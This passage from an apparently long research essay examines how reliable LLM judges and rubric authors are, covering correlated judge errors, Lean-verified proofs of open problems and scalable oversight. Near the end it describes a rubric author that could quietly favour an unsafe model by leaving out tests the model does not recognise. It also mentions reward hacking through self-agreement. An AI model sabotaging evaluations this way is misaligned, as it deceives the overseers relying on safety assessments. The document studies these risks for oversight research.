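The last column shows a drawback that the bound leaves out. A judge that can't solve a problem rejects every correct response to it. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out this risk in *Do Before You Judge*, where they also gave judges their own answers as references. On the multiple-choice test MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary judging only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly, a threshold they expect to vary between datasets. Zhou found something similar when judges picked the best of 16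 programs. Committing to an answer first reduced the gap between the acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that usually failed the tasks.

A stronger judge can run into the same limit. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs and repeatedly kept those that scored best on visible tests and on ratings by Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs received high scores but failed hidden tests. The typical program also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which do not touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When the judge committed to its own solution first, no program that failed the hidden tests received a high score.

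On a second task, reading durations such as hours and minutes from text, having the judge commit to its own solution first increased the number of overrated programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's solution accepted malformed inputs and passed 66.7% of the hidden checks. In one run, the programs also settled at a 66.7% pass rate, while their scores were 0.99.

### A rubric author's own answer key

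Zhou did not test rubric authors and names rubrics that a judge commits to as future work, so extending the bound to rubric authors is an inference. If a rubric's main criterion states the author's own answer and the judge applies it faithfully, the same bound should hold with the author's accuracy at solving the task in place of the judge's, and correct responses fail whenever the author's answer is wrong.

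A rubric author that writes before any response exists has one advantage over a judge because no response can influence its answer. *Compute as Teacher* loses this advantage because it builds the pseudo-reference from the same responses that the rubric will grade. If all eight responses contain the same error, the merged answer probably will too, and the rubric will then reward that error. The limit of 1 − solve accuracy still applies, but the actual rate may come close to it.

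The bound also gives a rough estimate of how much the extra computation helps. If Qwen 3 4B wrote keys for the competition maths problems from single attempts, the limit on wrong responses accepted would be about 21%. Merging eight attempts would lower it to about 15%, and a correct reference would lower it to zero. The 21% and 15% figures use the model's average accuracy, and the model would probably do worse on the problems that the policy gets wrong.

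The argument covers only criteria that depend on the answer. Many criteria in *Compute as Teacher* do not depend on it, such as the one about an empathetic tone. Open-ended tasks also have no agreed measure of solve accuracy.

### When the models make the same mistakes

The actual error stays below the bound only if the author, judge and evaluated model make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of some 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

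Choosing an author from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same developer share more errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds judges from different providers about as correlated as those from the same one. The results may differ because the first comes mainly from multiple-choice answers and the second from judgements of which response is better. The first paper also finds that more accurate models share more errors, so a more capable author is not necessarily more independent.

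Resemblance can also distort how a judge applies a good rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma-4B overrated its own responses on HealthBench by nearly 11 points. Llama models showed no strong bias of this kind.

In training, whether label errors share a pattern matters more than how frequent they are. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared updates from majority-vote answers with updates from correct answers, across whole batches of maths problems. The updates pointed in the same direction because the errors on different problems were unrelated and cancelled out. Randomly reversing up to 30% of correct labels also left the direction intact. Reversing the same share by a common rule changed it, when the rule penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones.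 This helps explain how a model can improve by training on its own labels, even when they add no information about any single question, although training on correct answers still gave better results.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that was trained on its own majority votes and came to answer "1" to almost every problem. Its reward kept rising because its attempts agreed with each other even when they were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose answer is 1.

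### Small models and grade-school maths

Zhou's main experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, on problems that leading models solve almost without error, and the low accuracy was artificial. With a Gemma policy, only three of five runs showed inflated acceptance. There was none on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the policy was already 89% accurate. The exact figures may not carry over to larger models, but the argument for the bound does not depend on model size, and Gozel's results with Claude Opus 4.8 fit it. Those results come from only four small programming tasks, two of which showed no effect. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

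These results are also limited to tasks whose answers a program can match exactly. On open-ended work, a judge without a reference can do better than they suggest. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write stories, using a frozen copy of the same model to choose the better of two. They gave the judge general criteria and added a new one every 100 steps, before the policy could learn to exploit the old ones. In 70.5% of comparisons, professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's. With a fixed rubric, the reward climbed but the stories did not consistently improve, much as in Zhou's experiments.

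On HealthBench, the same method with 13 general criteria improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for training with a separate rubric for each question. It used no reference answer or stronger model, which supports the view that recognising a good response can be easier than writing one. But Motwani and colleagues derived the 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, which gave the judge information about what physicians look for.

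For tasks with definite answers, Gozel suggests measuring how often a judge solves the task before relying on its own answer. Three attempts at each of the four programming tasks cost about 15 pence for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The check was this cheap only because the hidden tests already existed. Opus solved the interval task in one of its three attempts, while Haiku, which had also been much harder to fool on that task, solved it in all three. Neither model solved the duration task, where committing to an answer first had backfired.

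## Tasks whose answers nobody knows

Gozel's check on a judge would not work on open research problems, because they have no hidden tests or answer key. AI systems solved many such problems in autumn 2026, so people have now had to grade answers that nobody could have shown to a rubric author beforehand.

### Proofs that a program can check

One case concerns 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas made of clauses such as "x or y or not z". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause at once. Trying all the choices for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation that its model had found. According to Computational Complexity's *The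 Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, the new algorithm handles a formula with n variables and m clauses in time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where O(…) hides constant factors. Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √log n, which eventually drops below any fixed c. If we ignore the constant and use logarithms to base 2, it is 0.66 for n = 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 for n = 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

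OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The prover writes the theorem and every step of the argument in Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The program needs neither a reference answer nor the ability to find the proof itself.

Running the algorithm would not have shown whether the claimed refutation was correct. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so tests would have run only the exhaustive search, which everyone already knew worked.

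The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a similar case. It concerns how many edges a path between two corners of a polytope, the higher-dimensional relative of a polygon or cube, may need. A cube has d = 3 dimensions and n = 6 flat sides, and its opposite corners are n − d = 3 edges apart. Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough. After Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, attention moved to whether some polynomial in n and d is always enough. Kalai, who ran an online collaboration on that question in 2010, reports OpenAI's disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). Because the disproof came with a Lean certificate, Huiberts believed it without having looked at it (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). The smallest polytope in the construction apparently has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, so nobody will ever build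 it and count its edges. Quanta Magazine reported that a Lean check also gave mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

A rubric for such a problem needs only one criterion, that Lean accepts a proof of the conjecture or of its negation. The author does not have to guess whether the conjecture is true. This matters for the polynomial Hirsch conjecture because, according to Huiberts, some researchers expected it to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. The criterion does not contain the author's own answer, so the bound of 1 − solve accuracy does not apply. A weak author with no privileged information could write the criterion if it could state the conjecture correctly in Lean.

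Checking that proviso takes some expertise, because Lean would also accept a proof of a trivial statement that somebody had labelled "the hypothesis is false". Szeider therefore compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the hypothesis, without judging the proof itself, and found the statement correct. Its bound is weaker but still good enough for a refutation. Here a person could check the criterion with far less work than the answer would require.

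An exact checker is especially valuable when most attempts fail. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems in early October, but that its system had solved under 10% of the problems it received. Suppose a system submits a proof for each of 1,000 problems and 100 of the proofs are right. A judge that accepts all the right proofs and 5% of the wrong ones will accept 145 proofs, 45 of them wrong. Not every OpenAI manuscript has a Lean version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a web page Claude put together at Fortnow's request, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

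Lean also can't check whether a result is clear or useful. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted their own refutations of the hypothesis, aiming for simplicity instead of the best bound. A rubric that rewarded the best bound would have ranked these below the original, although Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Huiberts thinks the Hirsch result has limited practical relevance, because real software for such problems uses tricks that the conjecture leaves out. To reward clarity or relevance, a rubric author has to know what mathematicians want, which it can know before anybody has solved the problem.

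### Unsolved questions and secret solutions

*UQ* (2025) collects 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange websites. Models screen the proposed answers without a key, and people then try to verify those that pass. *First Proof* (2026), by contrast, consists of ten questions that mathematicians had already solved in their own research. They kept the solutions encrypted briefly after publishing the questions.

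The questions in *UQ* are open, so its screening models must rely on their own capability, and an error may go unnoticed until a person works through the answer. In *First Proof*, the human graders have privileged information that the models lack. A similar arrangement could measure a rubric author's capability. The author would write its rubric while the solution was still secret, and experts would compare the rubric with the solution after its release. This would largely remove a problem with the coding benchmarks, where an author may remember a solution it was never shown.

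### An enzyme system with an unknown function

Empirical science has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026).

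Before the search, a capable author could have written useful criteria requiring the agents to rule out known systems, look for the same genes in unrelated bacteria, and propose an experiment to distinguish between possible functions. It could not have written a criterion that stated the correct function. An ideal reasoner might work out much of what an enzyme does from its sequence, so in principle this limit is partly a matter of capability. In practice, biologists need a laboratory experiment, and the author cannot put the result into a rubric before somebody has run the experiment.

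Even the criterion "is new" can depend on hidden information. CNN reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. According to The New York Times (September 2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts. A judge with access only to the published literature could not have discovered the overlap.

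### Information that exists without an answer

A task can lack a reference answer and still have plenty of relevant information. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys where training rewards can come from when people no longer judge each response. Some rewards use evidence from outside the model, such as the result of running a program, acceptance by a formal checker, the outcome of a game or a visible change in the environment. Others use signals such as the model's own confidence or the agreement between its attempts. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

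Only the outside sources can add information about the answer. The table sorts them, along with two sources that come from people, by what a rubric author could have before any response exists.

| Source | Example | What the author can have in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Formal specification | The Lean statement of a conjecture | All of it |
| Executable check | A program that multiplies two proposed prime factors | The program, but not its result |
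| Experiment | A laboratory test of an enzyme | The procedure and the threshold for success |
| Later outcome | Whether a drug works in a trial | A demand for a prediction that the trial can confirm or refute |
| Expert who can exclude answers | A cardiologist who rules out heart disease | The exclusion, if the possible answers are known |
| What people want | A preference for stating assumptions | Most of it |

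The author can specify how the judge should obtain missing information from a check, an experiment or a later outcome. "The judge should run the program on these inputs" is a good criterion even if the author cannot predict the output. The judge needs access to a computer, a laboratory or next year's data to apply such criteria. If it has only the text of the response, it can only check something like "proposes a suitable experiment", which a response can satisfy and still be wrong.

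Records of failed research can also help a rubric author. *Aligning Autoresearch* describes Graveyard Bench, a benchmark whose tasks ask a model to propose a research idea and check whether earlier work has already ruled that direction out. Its sources include medical practices that randomised trials later overturned and psychological effects that other researchers could not reproduce. With these records, an author could write "does not propose a treatment that this trial found ineffective" without knowing which treatment works.

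### Experts who can only rule answers out

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, work out how useful it is for an expert to rule out a wrong answer. They consider problems that cross several fields, where no single expert can name the right answer. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease.

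Suppose each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. For every question, the evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks whether their answer is the right one. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator has an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, the evaluator knows one wrong answer. A wrong response will coincide with that excluded answer with probability 1/(K − 1), because the choice of specialist was random. If q is the share of responses that avoid the excluded answer, an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy is

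A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

For example, take 1,000 cases with five possible diagnoses each. If the model picks the excluded diagnosis in 100 of them, q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 4 × 0.9 − 3 = 60%. The 100 visible errors imply about 400 errors in total, since only one wrong response in four picks the excluded diagnosis.

Because an exclusion carries less information than an ordinary label, the evaluator needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions to reach the same precision. That is six times as many in this example, and about 4.3 times if the model is 90% accurate. Yin and colleagues also give two ways to combine many exclusions with a few ordinary labels, and they use the estimated accuracy to choose between designs for AI agents.

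The method works better for averages than for single responses. In the five-option example, a rubric with the criterion "does not diagnose heart disease" would pass three quarters of the wrong responses. More specialists can exclude the other wrong options, but once they have excluded all of them, they have produced the answer.

The estimate is also sensitive to mistakes by the specialists. Suppose 2% of the exclusions rule out the correct diagnosis. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would then appear to be about 56% accurate, and one with a true accuracy of 95% only 87.5%. As with an imperfect answer key, the most accurate model is underestimated the most. The method also assumes that someone can list the options, including the correct one. This is realistic for a diagnosis or a choice of investment, but less so for a research plan or the function of a new enzyme.

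### An author that writes its own tasks and answers

Without any of this outside information, the author's capability is the only possible source of its advantage. *Aligning Autoresearch* comes fairly close to this situation with AutoBenchmark, in which an AI agent creates a benchmark for other research agents. The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, decides what to measure and writes ten tasks, the grading criteria and a reference solution to each task. It then revises the benchmark over ten rounds to make it harder. Muse Spark also grades the answers and serves as all five judges that look for invalid tasks.

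Before any other model tries the tasks, a program runs the agent's reference solutions through the agent's grader and requires a score of at least 0.9. This confirms that the solutions and criteria agree, but the agent wrote both, so both could be wrong. Low scores from the other models don't prove that the tasks are good either, because an impossible task or a faulty grader would also lower their scores.

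Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the process, scored 98.0 out of 100. The researchers then had the agent build a benchmark on whether replies to peer reviewers resolve the reviewers' criticisms. Claude scored 83.1 when a person had described the aim in one sentence, and 65.9 when a person had written a detailed specification and selected the sources. On Graveyard Bench, the corresponding scores were 90.7 and 84.4. The judges found real faults, including answers that had leaked into evidence files meant to be neutral and a cited book chapter for which the agent had saved only a website's home page.

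The result without human direction comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose, and a harder benchmark is not always a better one. The researchers also expect the need for human direction to change as models improve. Still, the agent was the same model in every condition, so the lower scores came from information that people supplied. Some of that information was about what was worth measuring. The selected sources also included reviewers' later reactions to the replies, which nobody could reliably predict from the original criticism.

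### Whether criteria are easier to check than answers

If a superhuman author writes a rubric for an open problem, its criteria may all be right, but people have no answer key to check them against. They need another reason to trust the criteria. One reason would be that a criterion is a much smaller claim than an answer, so people can judge it without knowing the answer. A biologist who doesn't know what an enzyme does can still tell whether a control experiment is relevant. Likewise, the experts in the co-scientist study could judge rubric items without finding out which plan would work.

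Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a critic can help without solving a task or deciding which answer is right. Like a good criterion, a critique can point out a missing condition or a boundary case to check. In their tests, a strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On 60 competition maths problems, the weak model solved 40.0% by itself and the strong model solved 71.7%. With the weak model's critiques, the strong model solved 75.0%, or two more problems.

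The effect was larger on two other tests. With sixteen attempts, of which only one had to be right, the results were:

| Condition | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Weak model's critiques | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Critiques chosen for doing harm | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On the science questions, the entire benefit depended on the quality of the critiques. On the instruction-following test, the model did far better with a critique than without one, even when Jin and colleagues had selected the critiques because they had led to worse answers. Much of that gain probably came from having a second try. A strong model that revised its answer without a critique would have been a useful comparison.

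The training method of Jin and colleagues also requires known answers. They keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant. Nobody could apply the first test to an open problem. Their results are therefore good evidence that a weak supervisor can produce useful critiques, but weaker evidence that it can tell them from misleading ones.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are much less optimistic. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. Some of this work is what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, those "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". One example would be deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned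 model reveals about a much larger one.

Splitting such a task into smaller questions leaves some that still need judgement. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting helps if people judge each part more reliably than the whole, but leave open whether this holds for the research they have in mind. It clearly held for Szeider's check, because the Exponential Time Hypothesis had a precise definition long before anybody refuted it. "This model will not deceive its developers" has no such definition, so a rubric author has to choose measurable stand-ins. Judging whether those stand-ins are good enough may be the hardest part of the original question.

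Bowkis and colleagues use nineteenth-century physics to illustrate flawed expert judgement. Most physicists then believed that light travels through a medium called the aether. A rubric written in 1880 to grade theories of light might well have included "explains how the aether carries the waves". Leading experts would have approved this criterion, and it would have penalised Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovered because experiments kept producing evidence against the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research may not get the same chance to correct its errors, since developers could release a dangerous model based on a mistaken assessment.

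They also give reasons to expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes mostly the errors that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Some correct arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow. And if agents start to design the measures that other agents optimise, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that relies on it. The same would be true of one strong author writing rubrics for thousands of tasks.

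A weighted rubric score also doesn't account for whether its criteria depend on one another. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, each checking for a finding that has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten findings are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, there is a 10% chance that they all fail together. A response that satisfies all ten criteria gets the same score in both cases, though independent findings give more reason to believe it.

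Neither side has direct evidence about rubrics for open research problems. The optimistic case seems strongest for criteria that people could have defined before seeing any answer, and for exclusions that an expert can defend. It is weaker on whether a rubric is complete. A reviewer can find each of ten criteria sensible without noticing that an eleventh, more important one is missing. The reviewer would need some of the knowledge they rely on the author for to notice the gap.

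### The author's motives

Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate sabotage aside, and their argument does not require dishonest agents. But a rubric author that wants a particular result can get it more easily when nobody has an answer key, without having to write any false criteria. In a rubric for a safety assessment, for example, it could give a high weight to good behaviour on published tests and leave out tests that the model does not recognise as tests. Each criterion would pass review, but the selection of criteria would still favour an unsafe model.

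Ordinary training incentives can have a similar effect without any hidden aim. In AutoBenchmark, an agent rewarded only for making other models fail could write impossible tasks, so the researchers added judges and hid some outside models' scores from the agent. A rubric author rewarded for high agreement between judges could likewise prefer criteria that are easy to apply over ones that matter.

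Writing the rubric before any response exists offers less protection if the author and the evaluated model are copies of the same model, because the author may be able to predict what its copy will write. A second strong model could look for gaps in the rubric, but it may well miss the same gaps the author missed.

The judge will often be of little help here. Suppose a rubric for a protein experiment requires the response to "keep the samples at 4 °C throughout". Almost any judge can check whether a response says so, but only one that knows this protein can tell whether the cold would ruin the experiment. Several judges would agree every time, but that would not be evidence that 4 °C is right. A vaguer criterion, such as "keeps the samples at a suitable temperature", would make the judge use its own knowledge, which helps if it knows more than the author about this point and hurts if it knows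 less.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on problems that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, and on finished research that is too recent for the models to have seen in training. Both would also work for testing rubric authors. An evaluator could have strong and weak authors write reference-free rubrics, let non-experts or weak judges apply them, and compare the verdicts with what the experts know. This would measure the gain from capability without privileged information, at least on problems people have solved. Nobody can directly measure how well success carries over to a task whose results nobody can evaluate, as Bowkis and colleagues point out about training on easier tasks.
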